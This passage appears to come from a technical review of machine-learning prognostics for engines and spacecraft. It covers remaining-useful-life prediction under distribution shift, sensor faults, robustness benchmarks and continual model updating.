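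The researchers gave each model only one sensor input, the static pressure at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor, because its trend tracked wear best. This made the comparison fair but limited the accuracy of all three models, and probably hurt the LSTM most, since neural networks usually benefit from more inputs. They trained the models on 64 engines from FD001, where the compressor wears out, and tested them on 16 others. They then took models trained on FD001 and tested them on FD003, a dataset that adds a second fault, a worn fan.

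The table gives the average RMSE in cycles and the coverage of the 95% intervals for these two tests and two others described below.

| Model | Same fault | Second fault added | Noise in training and test data | Only two training engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 38 / 33% | 94 / 26% | 47 / 24% | 60 / 20% |
| Adaptive semi-Markov model | 34 / 97% | 82 / 82% | 37 / 92% | 39 / 62% |
| Particle filter | 24 / 17% | 110 / 8% | 67 / 16% | 132 / 19% |

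The particle filter went from the most accurate model to the least accurate when the second fault was added. It depends on finding similar engines in its training data, and some engines in FD003 lasted far longer than any of those. The semi-Markov model did best because it could correct its timing whenever an engine moved to a new damage state, but its error still more than doubled.

The new fault does not explain the whole increase. Engines in the new dataset also last longer, which allows larger errors in cycles, and the published averages combine engines with worn compressors and engines with worn fans. The experiment shows that the models failed on the new dataset, but not how much of the failure was due to the fault rather than the longer lives.

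The errors were already large before the shift. A rule that ignored the sensor and subtracted each engine's age from the average life would be off by the difference between that engine's life and the average. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the standard deviation of engine lives in FD001 as 48.5 cycles. If the lives followed a normal distribution, the rule's average error would be about 39 cycles. The LSTM's error was 38 cycles, which suggests that it gained little from the sensor, although the 16 test engines may vary more or less than the full set. Published errors on FD001 for networks that use many sensors are about 15 to 24 cycles, but such studies commonly cap RUL at around 125 cycles, which removes the largest errors early in life.

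The intervals were also poor before any shift. The LSTM's covered a third of the true values and the particle filter's only 17%. The semi-Markov model's covered 97%, but they were very wide. Salinas-Camus and colleagues measured width with a sum that gives more weight to the later part of an engine's life. For an engine that lasts 200 cycles, the semi-Markov model's score corresponds to a constant width of about 160 cycles, compared with 34 for the LSTM and 19 for the particle filter. An interval of 160 cycles is almost useless for deciding when to stop using an engine. Recalibration can change the width of the intervals, but it doesn't improve the underlying prediction.

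Even the original ranking depends on the settings. With nine damage states instead of seven, the semi-Markov model's error falls to 23 cycles, slightly below the particle filter's 24. The researchers kept seven because the larger model takes longer to train. The particle filter's error is 24 cycles with 150 particles, but 30 with 105 and 32 with 195. More particles should normally give a better approximation, so the result at 150 may be partly luck.

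For the noise test, the researchers added random noise to both the training and test data, so the models trained on readings as noisy as those in the test. The semi-Markov model lost little accuracy. The test measures how well each model learns from a noisy sensor, but not how it performs when a sensor that was clean during training becomes noisy in use. Measuring that requires separate benchmarks for sensor faults.

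The test with two training engines is closer to a spacecraft operator's situation. The semi-Markov model's error rose only from 34 to 39 cycles, while the particle filter's rose to 132, although the particle filter was consistently more accurate with nine or more training engines. With two engines, the semi-Markov model's coverage fell to 62% because its intervals became much narrower. Intervals based on two failures should be wider than those based on 64, but this model represents only the variation between engines, and two engines are too few to estimate that variation well.

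### What theory can promise about a new failure mode

Learning theory puts a limit on how much a shift can increase a model's error. The training conditions are called the source and the new conditions the target. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known form of the limit for classifiers, and the same argument works for RMSE:

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D + λ

Here e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the errors of model h on the source and the target, and D is the divergence between the two domains. Any two models of the same type, such as two LSTMs of the same design, have a root mean square difference between their predictions, which can change from source to target. D is the largest such change for any pair. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single model of this type can achieve.

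To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the difference between h and h*. That difference is at most D larger on the target than on the source, where it is at most the sum of the two models' errors. The target error of h is therefore at most e_S(h) + D plus the errors of h* on the source and the target, which sum to λ.

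Engineers can measure the source error on engines they kept out of training, and they can estimate D from unlabelled telemetry from the new conditions. To estimate λ, however, they need to know how long machines lasted under those conditions. For a new failure mode, nobody knows this until several machines have failed that way, and before the first such failure there is no telemetry for estimating D either.

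λ can be large even when the telemetry looks completely familiar. Suppose the same pressure reading means that 100 cycles remain if the compressor is worn, but 200 if the fan is worn. If the readings have the same distribution under both faults, D is zero. But whatever RUL a model predicts from that reading, its errors for the two faults add up to at least 100 cycles, so λ is at least 100. In the terms used earlier, p(x) has stayed the same while p(y|x) has changed. A check for unusual telemetry would find nothing wrong.

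Something similar may have happened in the Delft experiment. The LSTM's error rose by 56 cycles, so D and λ must have totalled at least 56 cycles. *Prognostics for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Health Management under Multiple Unknown Failure Modes* (Peters, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) lists five FD003 channels that generally move in opposite directions under the two faults. The pressure that the Delft models used is not one of them, so it may not have shown which part was wearing out. More sensors could have reduced λ. Domain adaptation methods that only make source and target data look alike reduce D but may not reduce λ.

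The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that a model will fail. Engineers therefore cannot use the bound to decide when to switch a model off.

### When known physics helps

Another way to cope with scarce failure data is to build known physics into the model. Le and Nguyen calculate how many fewer complete run-to-failure records the model then needs. They count all the readings from one machine as a single sample, because those readings depend on each other and describe only one failure.

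Their calculation uses the model's pseudo-dimension p, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With n run-to-failure records and a maximum RUL of B, their working formula is

RMSE ≈ 0.126 · B · √(p/n)

The constant 0.126 comes from published turbofan results. For an LSTM with about 5,000 weights, p is roughly 320. With B at 125 cycles, the formula requires 198 engines for an RMSE of 20 cycles. If engineers know the general law that wear follows, the model has to learn only the law's parameters and a simple correction, which reduces p to 23 and the requirement to 14 engines. A simple linear model already has a p of 22, so knowing the law doesn't reduce the number of engines it needs. Known physics helps most when a flexible model has few failures to learn from.

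This holds only if the law is right. A wrong law adds an error that more data cannot remove. Le and Nguyen give the example of bearings whose damage grows with the cube of time, slowly at first and then rapidly. If t is the fraction of life used and a model assumes a straight line instead, the mean squared error in the damage curve is

∫₀¹ (t³ − t)² dt = 0.076

The square root is 0.28, so the error in remaining useful life stays near 28% of the average life, or about 4,300 seconds for the bearings in the example. An exponential curve fits the cubic one much better and leaves an error of about 500 seconds.

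A wrong physical law can still be better than none when data are very scarce. The bearing benchmark has only six training records. For that number, the working formula gives an error of about 14,700 seconds for a small network without physics and about 5,000 seconds for the straight-line model, including its permanent error. The network would become more accurate at about 66 bearings. Few spacecraft components will ever have that many recorded failures, so even rough physics is often worth including.

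The estimates are approximate. On average, Le and Nguyen's predictions were within a factor of two to three of published results, but for batteries the formula without physics gave an error almost eight times too high. The formula is also not a guarantee. Their actual theorem limits the gap between a model's mean squared error in training and its true value to

B² · √( (2p · ln(2en/p) + 2 · ln(4/δ)) / n )

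where e is Euler's number and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For the LSTM with 100 engines and a δ of 5%, this comes to 1.9 · B². Since no squared error can exceed B², the theorem promises nothing in this case. The model with physics gets 1.2 · B², which is no more useful.

Incomplete records are another problem, because operators often retire machines or lose contact with them before they fail. In Le and Nguyen's theory, a record of a cubic-wear bearing that stops halfway through its life carries 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the information about its condition that a complete record would. An operator would need at least 32 such records to replace each complete one. If reaction wheel bearings wear in this way, years of telemetry from healthy wheels may therefore be of very little use for learning how a wheel's life ends.

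All these results assume that future machines come from the same population as the training machines, and a new failure mode breaks that assumption. If the new mode also follows a different physical law, the model's built-in physics that reduced the need for data becomes a permanent source of error.

### Finding a faulty valve without a stable start

Even without a complete wear law, physics can also help identify which part of a signal to use. In JAXA's simulated spacecraft propulsion system, for example, solenoid valves, which open and close by electromagnet, control the flow of propellant. A faulty valve opens only partway, and the task is to estimate, using pressure readings, how far it opens.

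JAXA's simulator produced 177 training cases from three spacecraft and 46 test cases, half of them from a fourth spacecraft not in the training data. Each case lasts 1.2 seconds, during which the valves open and close three times while seven sensors record the pressure a thousand times a second. JAXA released the data for a competition in 2023, and the top three teams' models were very accurate.

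Minami, Ji and Lee found in *PHM for Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* that those models depended on a flaw in the data. All three teams had used the first tenth of a second, when the pressure had no noise and every case with the same health condition had identical readings. A real propulsion system never starts from exactly the same state twice, because earlier operations and the surrounding temperature affect the pressure.

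They therefore tested two of the competition's methods on the second and third openings only, where the cases do vary. One method fits a polynomial to the pressure drop just after the valve opens. The other compares the whole pressure curve with the training curves. Each case scores 20 minus the error in percentage points, with a minimum of zero, and cases from the unfamiliar spacecraft count double.

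The pressure-drop method scored 96% of the maximum, which means an average error of 0.8 percentage points if no single error exceeded 20. The comparison method's score fell from 89% to 48%, and the lower score means an average error of at least 10 points. The pressure-drop method probably did better because the initial drop depends directly on how far the valve has opened, while the rest of the curve also varies for reasons unrelated to the fault.

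Minami and colleagues also tested the models using only readings taken while the valves were closed. They argue that an open valve exposes the system to outside influences that the simulation may not reproduce. Because this task was harder, the models only had to choose a range for the valve opening. A method that used the pressure rise after closing was right in 70% of cases, while one that compared curves over 10 milliseconds was right in all of them. The pressure rise is harder to interpret because it spreads through the whole system and the moment of closing varies.

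The ranking of the two approaches reversed when the signal changed, so engineers can call either one robust only for a particular signal and kind of variation. The perfect score calls for caution because the researchers obtained it with the best of three window lengths, 10 milliseconds, on a test set of at most 46 cases. Both tests concern only the size of the opening. The pressure-rise method uses the pressure at the faulty valve, so another method would first have to detect the fault and find the valve.

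### Unlabelled failures in deep-space habitats

Engineers may never learn why a component failed. Peters and colleagues cite an analysis of problem reports from the International Space Station, which listed the root cause of many electrical faults as unknown. They developed a method that learns from unlabeled failures, for use in deep-space habitats such as the planned lunar station Gateway. These habitats would have to run for long periods without a crew and would have far more sensors than anyone could check by hand.

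The method has an offline and an online phase. In the offline phase, it reduces each sensor's curve to a few numbers that describe its shape. It then assumes that the logarithm of the time to failure T depends on these numbers in a different way for each failure mode k:

ln T = β₀ₖ + Σ xₚ · βₚₖ + random error

Here xₚ contains the numbers from sensor p, and βₚₖ shows how strongly they affect the predicted lifetime under mode k. Neither the coefficients nor the modes are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between calculating how probable each mode is for each past failure, given the current coefficients, and refitting the coefficients using those probabilities. A penalty pushes small coefficients to zero, which removes sensors that contribute little to the prediction for each mode.

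In the online phase, the method compares a machine that is wearing out with past failures and assigns it the most common failure mode among the most similar ones. It then predicts RUL with a regression for that mode, using only the sensors selected for it. The method gives less weight to past failures that look unusual for their assigned mode, because some of the inferred labels will be wrong. It repeats these steps as new data arrive, without an operator.

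Peters and colleagues first tested the method on signals from abstract equations that do not represent any real habitat equipment. The tests used 20 sensors, two failure modes and 320 training failures. With the noisiest signals, the method put too many failures into the same group, so it assigned the correct mode to 55% of one type and 91% of the other. With cleaner signals, it was right for 83% to 89% of each type. It was less successful at choosing sensors. Only four sensors per mode carried strong information, but the method kept all 20 in the two noisier datasets and dropped just one per mode in the cleanest.

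The prediction errors generally fell until about halfway through a machine's life and then stopped falling. One possible cause is that the method chooses sensors using only data up to the earliest failure in the training set. It may give too little weight to sensors that become informative late in life, when accurate forecasts matter most.

The second test used FD003, the turbofan dataset that caused the large errors in the Delft experiment. The two results are not comparable because this time the training data included both faults. The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones, one given every failure mode in the training data and one given some of them. Their method was more accurate for long-range predictions, which would help a habitat's operators order spare parts in time, but it was less accurate than both across all engines with at most 40 cycles left.

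Peters and colleagues divide each error by the engine's whole life, which also makes errors near the end of its life look small. For an engine that lasts 200 cycles, a 5% error is 10 cycles, which is half the time left to act when only 20 cycles remain.

Neither test used telemetry from a habitat, and both provided at least 100 training failures. No crew could accept that many failures in a life-support system, so the records would have to come from ground tests or from large numbers of similar parts. The failure modes are also unknown only in a limited sense, because engineers must state in advance how many there are, each machine may have only one, and the tests contain no mode that is missing from the training data. Like any classifier with a fixed list of faults, the method would assign a new kind of failure to a known mode and then predict the remaining life with the wrong sensors and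 regression.

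## Sensors that drift, stick or fail

Sensors age and break, and a model trained on healthy sensors can then mistake a healthy machine for a failing one, or the reverse. The methods described so far mostly treat a reading as the machine's true state plus random noise. Even in the Delft noise test, the models had trained on noise like that in the test data.

### How a reading goes wrong

A simple equation relates a sensor's reading z at time t to the true value v:

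z(t) = g · v(t) + b + n(t)

Here g is the gain, b is the bias and n is random noise. A healthy sensor has a gain of 1, a bias of 0 and little noise. The table shows how each common fault changes the equation and what can cause it on a remote machine.

| Fault | Change in the equation | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | b takes a constant value other than 0 | Radiation shifts an amplifier's offset; calibration was wrong at launch |
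| Drift | b or g changes slowly | Radiation dose builds up; marine growth covers an underwater probe |
| Gain error | g moves away from 1 | Dirt or radiation-darkened glass blocks part of the light to an optical sensor |
| Noise growth | The spread of n increases | Thermal cycling loosens a contact; radiation damages a detector |
| Stuck value | g and n fall to 0, and b keeps one value | A converter freezes; growth or ice jams a moving part |
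| Dropout | No z arrives | Packets get lost; a wire breaks; power fails |
| Timing error | z(t) contains v(t − δ), with a delay δ | A clock drifts; packets arrive late |

One cause can produce several sensor faults in turn. A satellite in low orbit passes through Earth's shadow about every 90 minutes, so some of its solder joints warm and cool nearly 6,000 times a year. This can crack a joint, which may first add noise to the sensor's signal and later cut it off.

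Sensor faults can also be large. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites aerospace work that lists biases of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value and gains as low as 0.3. The type of fault depends more on how a sensor works than on where it is used, according to research cited in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026). Tests on cars or factories can therefore show what a fault does to a model, but not how often it will occur in orbit.

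### One reading with two explanations

A slow rise in a reading can come from the sensor or from the machine. Suppose a heater warms a propellant tank, and sensor A on the tank reads a steady 20 °C after launch. The reading then climbs to 23 °C over two years. The heater may be supplying too much power and making the tank 3 °C warmer, or the sensor may have drifted by 3 °C. With a gain of 1 and little noise, the reading shows only that v + b = 23, where v is the true temperature and b is the sensor's bias. A longer record from the same sensor does not help, because any slow change in v could equally be a change in b.

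A second sensor, B, still reads 20 °C. Subtracting the two readings removes the true temperature and leaves the difference between the biases, 3 °C. If the tank is equally warm at both points, at least one sensor must be wrong, but the readings don't show which.

A third sensor, C, reads 20.2 °C. Software can now vote by taking the median of the three readings, 20.2 °C, and flag A as the likely faulty sensor. This works if at most one sensor is wrong.

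Extra sensors add mass and wiring, so engineers may use a physical relation instead of sensor C. Once the tank's temperature has settled, the heater power P equals the heat that the tank loses to its surroundings:

P = G · (v − v₀)

If the surroundings are at v₀ = −20 °C and the tank loses G = 0.5 W per degree of difference, a heater power of P = 20 W keeps the tank at 20 °C. Keeping it at 23 °C would take 21.5 W. If telemetry shows 20 W, sensor B is right and A has drifted. The check requires accurate values for P, G and v₀, because a 3 °C difference in tank temperature changes the required power by only 1.5 W.

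The equation can also become wrong. If the insulation wears and G rises to 0.54, the same 20 W keeps the tank at only 17 °C. Both sensors correctly read 17 °C, while the equation with the old G still gives 20 °C. Software that relied on the equation would reject two good sensors and miss the worn insulation.

The ambiguity is worse when a controller uses the faulty sensor. If a thermostat keeps sensor A's reading at 20 °C while A drifts upwards by 3 °C, the tank cools to 17 °C and the heater power falls to 18.5 W, but A's reading still looks normal. The sensor fault has caused a real fault in the machine, and a larger drift could let the propellant freeze.

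Operators have used physical relations to replace the readings of failed sensors. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) describes a case at Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The main coil for measuring the plasma current failed in the machine's last year of operation. Operators then calculated the current from other magnetic sensors using Ampère's law, which relates a current to the magnetic field around it. The system that predicted sudden losses of the plasma detected as many of them as before.

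### When sensors fail together

Voting relies on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 5% chance of drifting in a given year. The vote can go wrong only if at least two drift, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. Now suppose the sensors share a voltage reference that has a 1% chance of shifting, which would move all three readings. The chance of a wrong result rises to 1.7%, and the shared reference accounts for most of it. After such a shift, the three readings still agree, so the vote does not detect the error.

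A single cause can disrupt several sensors at once in the field. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every thermistor, a sensor whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. Gupta found another example in records of 300 experiments at MAST, a British tokamak. Two very different instruments started recording late by the same amount because one trigger started both. The delays can't have matched in every experiment, because one instrument's data were missing entirely from 23 experiments and the other's from only 7.

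Separate power supplies and converters reduce this risk. The heater relation also helps because it uses electrical power instead of another thermometer, but only if the power measurement does not rely on the same voltage reference.

### Forecasting with faulty inputs

Learned models also use relations between channels, but nobody writes those relations down or checks them one by one. Windmann and colleagues built SensorFault-Bench to measure how well forecasting models perform when some inputs are wrong, which matters for detectors that rely on forecasts, such as Telemanom.

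The benchmark's four datasets come from an air-quality station in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and 862 road sensors; none come from spacecraft. Each model reads 96 hours of hourly data and forecasts the next 6 or 96 hours. The researchers corrupt only the input and compare the forecast with the recorded outcome, so any additional error comes from the simulated fault.

Four of the eight fault scenarios change the sensor values by adding a constant offset (which the researchers call drift), lowering the gain, adding noise or inserting a single spike. Two others stretch or compress half of the input window in time. The seventh freezes individual channels, and the eighth removes a segment of data from all channels at once and fills the gap with the last known values.

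A severity s between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault. At s = 1, the offset is 0.75 of the channel's standard deviation, the gain is 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the channel's own, and the spike is 7.5 standard deviations high. Severity also determines how many channels a fault affects, up to half of them, except in the scenario that removes data from every channel.

The researchers draw fault severities at random and calculate the mean squared error (MSE), the square of the RMSE. They define degradation as the MSE under a fault divided by the MSE on clean data. Each model's main score is its highest degradation across the eight scenarios, so a score of 1 would mean that no fault increased the model's error.

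The table shows the best model on each dataset by three measures. DLinear is a linear model, and GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. ModernTCN uses convolutions, TSMixer uses simple layers that mix information across time and channels, and PatchTST is a transformer.

| Dataset | Lowest MSE on clean data | Lowest MSE under the model's worst fault | Lowest degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
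| Air quality | GRU, 0.281 | GRU, 0.352 | TSMixer, 1.15 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 0.368 | GRU, 1.06 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | DLinear, 0.548 | GRU, 1.06 |
| Road traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | ModernTCN, 0.728 | DLinear, 1.18 |

On three of the four datasets, the most accurate model on clean data was not the most accurate under faults, but its MSE under its worst fault was only 3% to 8% above the best model's. A model whose error rises less under faults can still be less accurate under them. On the transformer data, GRU's error rose by just 6%, from 0.664 to 0.707, while PatchTST's rose by 31% but reached only 0.566.

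Degradation also depends heavily on what the model forecasts. When the learned models forecast all seven transformer channels six hours ahead, the worst fault raised their MSE by 19% to 44%. When they forecast only the oil temperature, the worst fault raised their MSE to about six times the clean value. The clean error was very small in that case, so the same faults had a larger relative effect. A telemetry detector that predicts a channel's next value is closer to this second task, which suggests that the table understates how much faults would degrade it.

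Windmann and colleagues also tested Chronos-2, a general forecasting model pretrained on many time series, without training it further on the four datasets. Such a model would be convenient for a new satellite with no archived data. On the turbine data, Chronos-2 was less accurate than a rule that repeats the last value. On the transformer and road data, it had the highest degradation of any model, and frozen channels did the most harm. A frozen channel looks like a stable process, and the model cannot distinguish the two from its input.

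### Virtual sensors with faulty inputs

A virtual sensor estimates a quantity from other measurements, such as a battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature. It serves the same purpose as the heater equation but is learned from data. Brandt and colleagues tested virtual sensors on nine datasets from six fields, including batteries, vehicles and a simulated chemical plant.

The MuViS-C benchmark applies each of ten fault types to one channel at a time, at 20 severities. Its largest offset is three standard deviations, four times the largest in SensorFault-Bench. The main relative score is the average RMSE over all faults, channels and severities, divided by the RMSE on clean data. Because this score uses RMSE instead of MSE, it is not directly comparable with SensorFault-Bench scores.

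ModernTCN had the lowest error on clean data in this benchmark but the worst relative score, 2.11. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored 1.28. The published averages imply that ModernTCN's error was about 29% lower than XGBoost's on clean data but about 17% higher under faults. Accuracy on clean data therefore does not reliably predict accuracy under faults, and engineers have to test both.

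Faults in a single channel made every model less accurate, in at least one setting, than always predicting the average of the training data. The battery models, which had seven input channels, were affected most, and their average error at least doubled. On the chemical plant, which has 33 channels, six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their error without faults. Having more channels may have helped, although other differences between the datasets could also explain the gap.

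A low-severity fault in MuViS-C can still be large. For a stuck sensor, severity sets the value at which the reading freezes, from the channel's mean to three standard deviations above it, so even the lowest setting removes all the information in that channel. Some models did worse than the simple average at the lowest severity tested, but this does not prove that a tiny offset would have the same effect.

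### Training models to expect faults

Engineers can expose a model to bad data during training. Brandt and colleagues tried three ways on the same transformer network. Adversarial training, developed as a defence against malicious inputs, changes the inputs slightly in whatever way most increases the model's error. Sensor dropout hides whole channels at random. In the third method, the network learns to reconstruct channels corrupted by simulated faults before learning the actual task.

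The first column of figures below is the benchmark's relative score. The other two compare each version with the ordinary network and are calculated from the published averages.

| Training method | Error under faults ÷ own clean error | Change in clean error | Change in error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.72 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 1.25 | +33% | −3% |
| Sensor dropout | 1.48 | +27% | +10% |
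| Reconstruction of simulated faults | 1.27 | +20% | −11% |

All three methods improve the relative score, but largely because they make the model worse on clean data. Sensor dropout increases the average error under faults. Only the reconstruction method reduces that error by a useful amount, and it raises the error on clean data by a fifth. Operators would have to accept this larger everyday error in exchange for protection against faults that may be rare.

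In SensorFault-Bench, adversarial training lowered degradation by an average of 0.14 on the air-quality data and 0.06 on the turbine data, with almost no change in clean error. Clean error may have changed so little partly because the researchers chose each model's settings by its clean accuracy, which would favour mild versions of the method. On the road data, adversarial training slightly increased degradation.

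Windmann and colleagues also trained models on seven simulated faults related but not identical to the eight test scenarios. Degradation fell by no more than 0.04 on any dataset. On the air-quality and turbine data, the method helped in some training runs but not in others. These results are weak evidence that training on one set of faults prepares a model for others.

Some defences against other kinds of shift worsen the effects of sensor faults. Reversible instance normalisation rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the current window, which helps a model follow slow changes in level. This method increased degradation on all four datasets, by 0.05 to 0.27. A stuck or biased reading changes the mean and standard deviation, which may distort the whole window.

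### Marking missing data

A mask is an extra input that is 1 where a reading is real and 0 where it is missing. It would let the algorithms in the European Space Agency benchmark tell new measurements from repeated ones.

Zhuang, Shu and colleagues (2026) used masks in *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations*. Their model takes the mask as input along with the sensor values. It treats the engine's health as changing continuously, so the readings do not need to be evenly spaced. It also adds a constant downward trend to the health estimate, because wear does not normally reverse.

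On the C-MAPSS dataset FD001, the model's RMSE was 16.7 cycles with 50% of readings missing, 18.2 with 70% and 19.4 with 90%. Over the same range, the error of an LSTM that filled the gaps by interpolation rose from 24.1 to 38.5 cycles, and that of an earlier continuous-time model without the wear trend rose from 20.6 to 23.8. The earlier model therefore achieved most of the advantage over interpolation at 90% without the wear trend, although the published figures don't isolate the mask's contribution.

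The pattern of missing data mattered as well as the amount. On N-CMAPSS, a newer set of simulated engine data, the error was 7.4 cycles in the basic test. It rose to only 8.4 when the gaps became much longer, but to 19.1 when they became more frequent. During a gap, the health estimate follows the built-in trend more than the data. If a new kind of damage speeds up wear during a gap, the model cannot detect it until readings return.

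### Reconstructing lost channels

Missing readings can also harm forecasts for sensors that still work. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, mostly with data from road detectors. The paper's forecasting model turns each detector's recent history into an embedding (a list of numbers), pools the embeddings into a summary of the whole network, and uses that summary in every detector's forecast. When a detector fails, standard software fills its channel with the long-term average, and these false values enter the summary.

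On one network of 358 detectors, a model that pooled data across detectors had 43% less error than a model that forecast each detector from its own history. After half the detectors failed, the pooled model was 7% worse than the separate forecasts, even though the researchers scored only the forecasts for detectors that still worked.

A simple repair uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to reconstruct the missing readings from the remaining detectors. It reduced the error by 38% compared with filling in averages. The researchers' own method reconstructs the missing embeddings instead of the readings and reduced the error by a further 14%. On a second network, the reductions were 20% and a further 29%. With half the detectors missing, the pooled model with reconstructed embeddings was about as accurate as it had been with all of them.

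The method adds about a third to the model's 3.75 million parameters, and each forecast takes 9% to 69% longer than with ridge regression. The extra computation is trivial for a traffic control centre but may matter on a spacecraft computer. The method also brings almost no benefit where channels are only weakly related. On electricity consumption data, pooling channels had improved forecasts by only 4%, so there was little improvement to lose. Engineers can measure the gain from pooling on intact data before deciding whether to add the method.

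The model's main limitation is that it needs a list of the detectors that have failed. When the researchers withheld this list after half the detectors had failed, the error rose by 31% to 38%. A drifting detector is harder to identify than a silent one because it keeps sending plausible values.

### Checking sensors before using them

Validation software tests sensor readings before they reach the prediction model. It can recognise a dropout because no new data arrive, and often a stuck value because the reading stops varying. To detect bias or drift, it must estimate the reading from other channels and flag the measured reading if it differs too much from the estimate.

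Small drifts can pass this test. If the estimate of the tank temperature has a standard error of 1.5 °C, a limit of three standard errors is 4.5 °C, so the software would accept sensor A's 3 °C drift. Averaging the difference over several weeks makes the test more sensitive, as long as the estimate does not drift too.

Brandt and colleagues simulated a perfect check by replacing each faulty channel with its training average. They gave the result to the network trained with sensor dropout, which had learned to work without some channels. Its average error was only 3% higher than with healthy sensors. But its error with healthy sensors was already 27% higher than the ordinary network's, so the result was about 31% worse than the ordinary network with healthy sensors. A real check would also miss some faults and reject some good sensors.

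### How reconstruction can hide a real fault

Validation and reconstruction both depend on the usual relations between channels, but a fault in the machine breaks those relations just as a sensor fault does. If part of the tank's heater overheats, the nearest sensor may correctly read 35 °C while two others, further away, read 20 °C. Voting software would reject the 35 °C reading. Reconstruction would then replace it with a value close to 20 °C, and the data sent to the health model would no longer show the overheating.

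The same could happen to a reaction wheel. Suppose software had rejected the unusual motor current readings from Kepler's wheel 4 and replaced them with estimates based on the other wheels. Because the estimates would have relied on the normal relation between the wheels, they would have matched those of a healthy wheel, and the main evidence of the coming failure would have been lost.

SensorFault-Bench, MuViS-C and the road-detector tests cannot measure this danger. They corrupt or remove readings but leave the underlying process as recorded, so ignoring an odd reading is always the right choice. A test for health management also needs cases where the odd reading is correct.

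Reconstructed values are still useful for keeping a controller or a forecast running. The software should store the original reading alongside the replacement, mark the replacement as an estimate, and not count it as evidence that the component is healthy. It should also pass the disagreement between the two values to the diagnosis stage, which should treat both a sensor fault and a component fault as possible until other evidence distinguishes them.

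### Sensor faults that come with the failure

Most benchmarks inject sensor faults at random times. On a real machine, the same event can damage a component and its sensors, so sensor faults can be most common when the readings are most needed. For example, a short circuit may cut power to both, and a spacecraft that loses control of its orientation may turn its antenna away from Earth and lose contact.

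Suppose a sensor gives faulty readings 30% of the time during the last 1% of a component's life, and 1% of the time before that. About 23% of its faulty readings fall in that last 1%. A test that spreads faults evenly over the component's life puts only 1% of them there, so its average score barely reflects performance close to failure.

Zhuang and colleagues simulated one version of this problem by making sensor noise grow as the engine wore out. At the highest setting, the wear-dependent part of the noise made the variance at failure four times as large as in a healthy engine. Their model's error rose from 7.4 to 12.3 cycles, which was still the lowest of the eight methods they compared.

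Gupta removed the most recent input data from models that predict the plasma current in a tokamak a tenth of a second ahead. A sudden loss of plasma can damage the machine and may disturb the sensors just before it happens. Replacing the last tenth of the input with zeros roughly tripled an LSTM's error, while removing the first 60% had no effect. Filling this short gap with the last valid reading instead almost eliminated the added error, so most of it came from the false zeros. This helped much less with longer gaps, where the model lacked recent information.

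The effect on alarms was larger. With complete data, the LSTM warned before 52% of the plasma losses. With zeros in the last quarter of the input, it gave no warnings. When the missing values were replaced with their training average, it warned every time, although the same substitution had made the predicted current less accurate in a test with a longer gap.

That perfect result does not show that the repair works. All 50 test experiments ended in a loss of plasma, so a system that always raised the alarm would also have scored 100%. Gupta also chose the alarm thresholds on those same experiments, trained each model only once, and simulated the timing of the gaps. In the real MAST records, the most affected instruments had gaps at the start of an experiment, but tokamak specialists told Gupta that instruments on other machines more often fail once a loss of plasma has begun.

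## Adapting models as the system ages

Concept drift occurs even when all the sensors work, because bearings wear, insulation degrades, and operators adopt new routines as a mission goes on. A model that engineers never update therefore raises more and more false alarms. *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection* (Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues, 2016) presents an updating method for industrial processes to address the false alarms that slow, normal ageing causes.

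Whether a model should learn from new data depends on why the data changed. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas, 2021) gives examples from wind turbines. After technicians recalibrate a sensor or replace a part, the model needs to learn the new normal behaviour. Wear also changes the data, but the model is meant to detect it, so it should not learn to treat wear as normal.

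### Three ways to update a model

Neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier when they are trained only on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning aims to update a model without this loss. In *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025) compared three kinds of update on Mission 1 of ESA-ADB, the European Space Agency's anomaly detection benchmark. They updated an LSTM every month, training it on the first three weeks and testing its forecasts on the last week.

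The simplest update retrains the network on all past data plus the current month's data. A second uses only the current month's data, and a third, called replay, adds a small buffer of older data to it. The table gives the mean squared forecast error and the average memory saved compared with retraining on all the data.

| Update | 5 channels (group 13) | 42 channels (subsystem 6) | 56 target channels | Memory saved |
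|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.102 | 0.298 | 0.277 | – |
| Current month only | 0.390 | 1.185 | 0.843 | 90% |
| Replay | 0.092 | 0.297 | 0.328 | about 72% |

Replay was about as accurate as full retraining on the two smaller groups, but its error was 18% higher on the target channels. Training on the current month alone gave three to four times the error of full retraining, even though the test week came directly after the training weeks. This may be partly because Mission 1 has long-period seasonal patterns that three weeks of data cannot show.

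The study did not include a network that stayed unchanged, so it shows how the three updates compare but not how much better any of them is than no update.

The memory savings matter less on the ground than on board. Kotowski and colleagues needed 8.5 hours to train their version of Telemanom on the first half of Mission 1 with all channels. A control centre could repeat that training once a month, but a spacecraft computer probably could not, and it may not have room to store years of telemetry.

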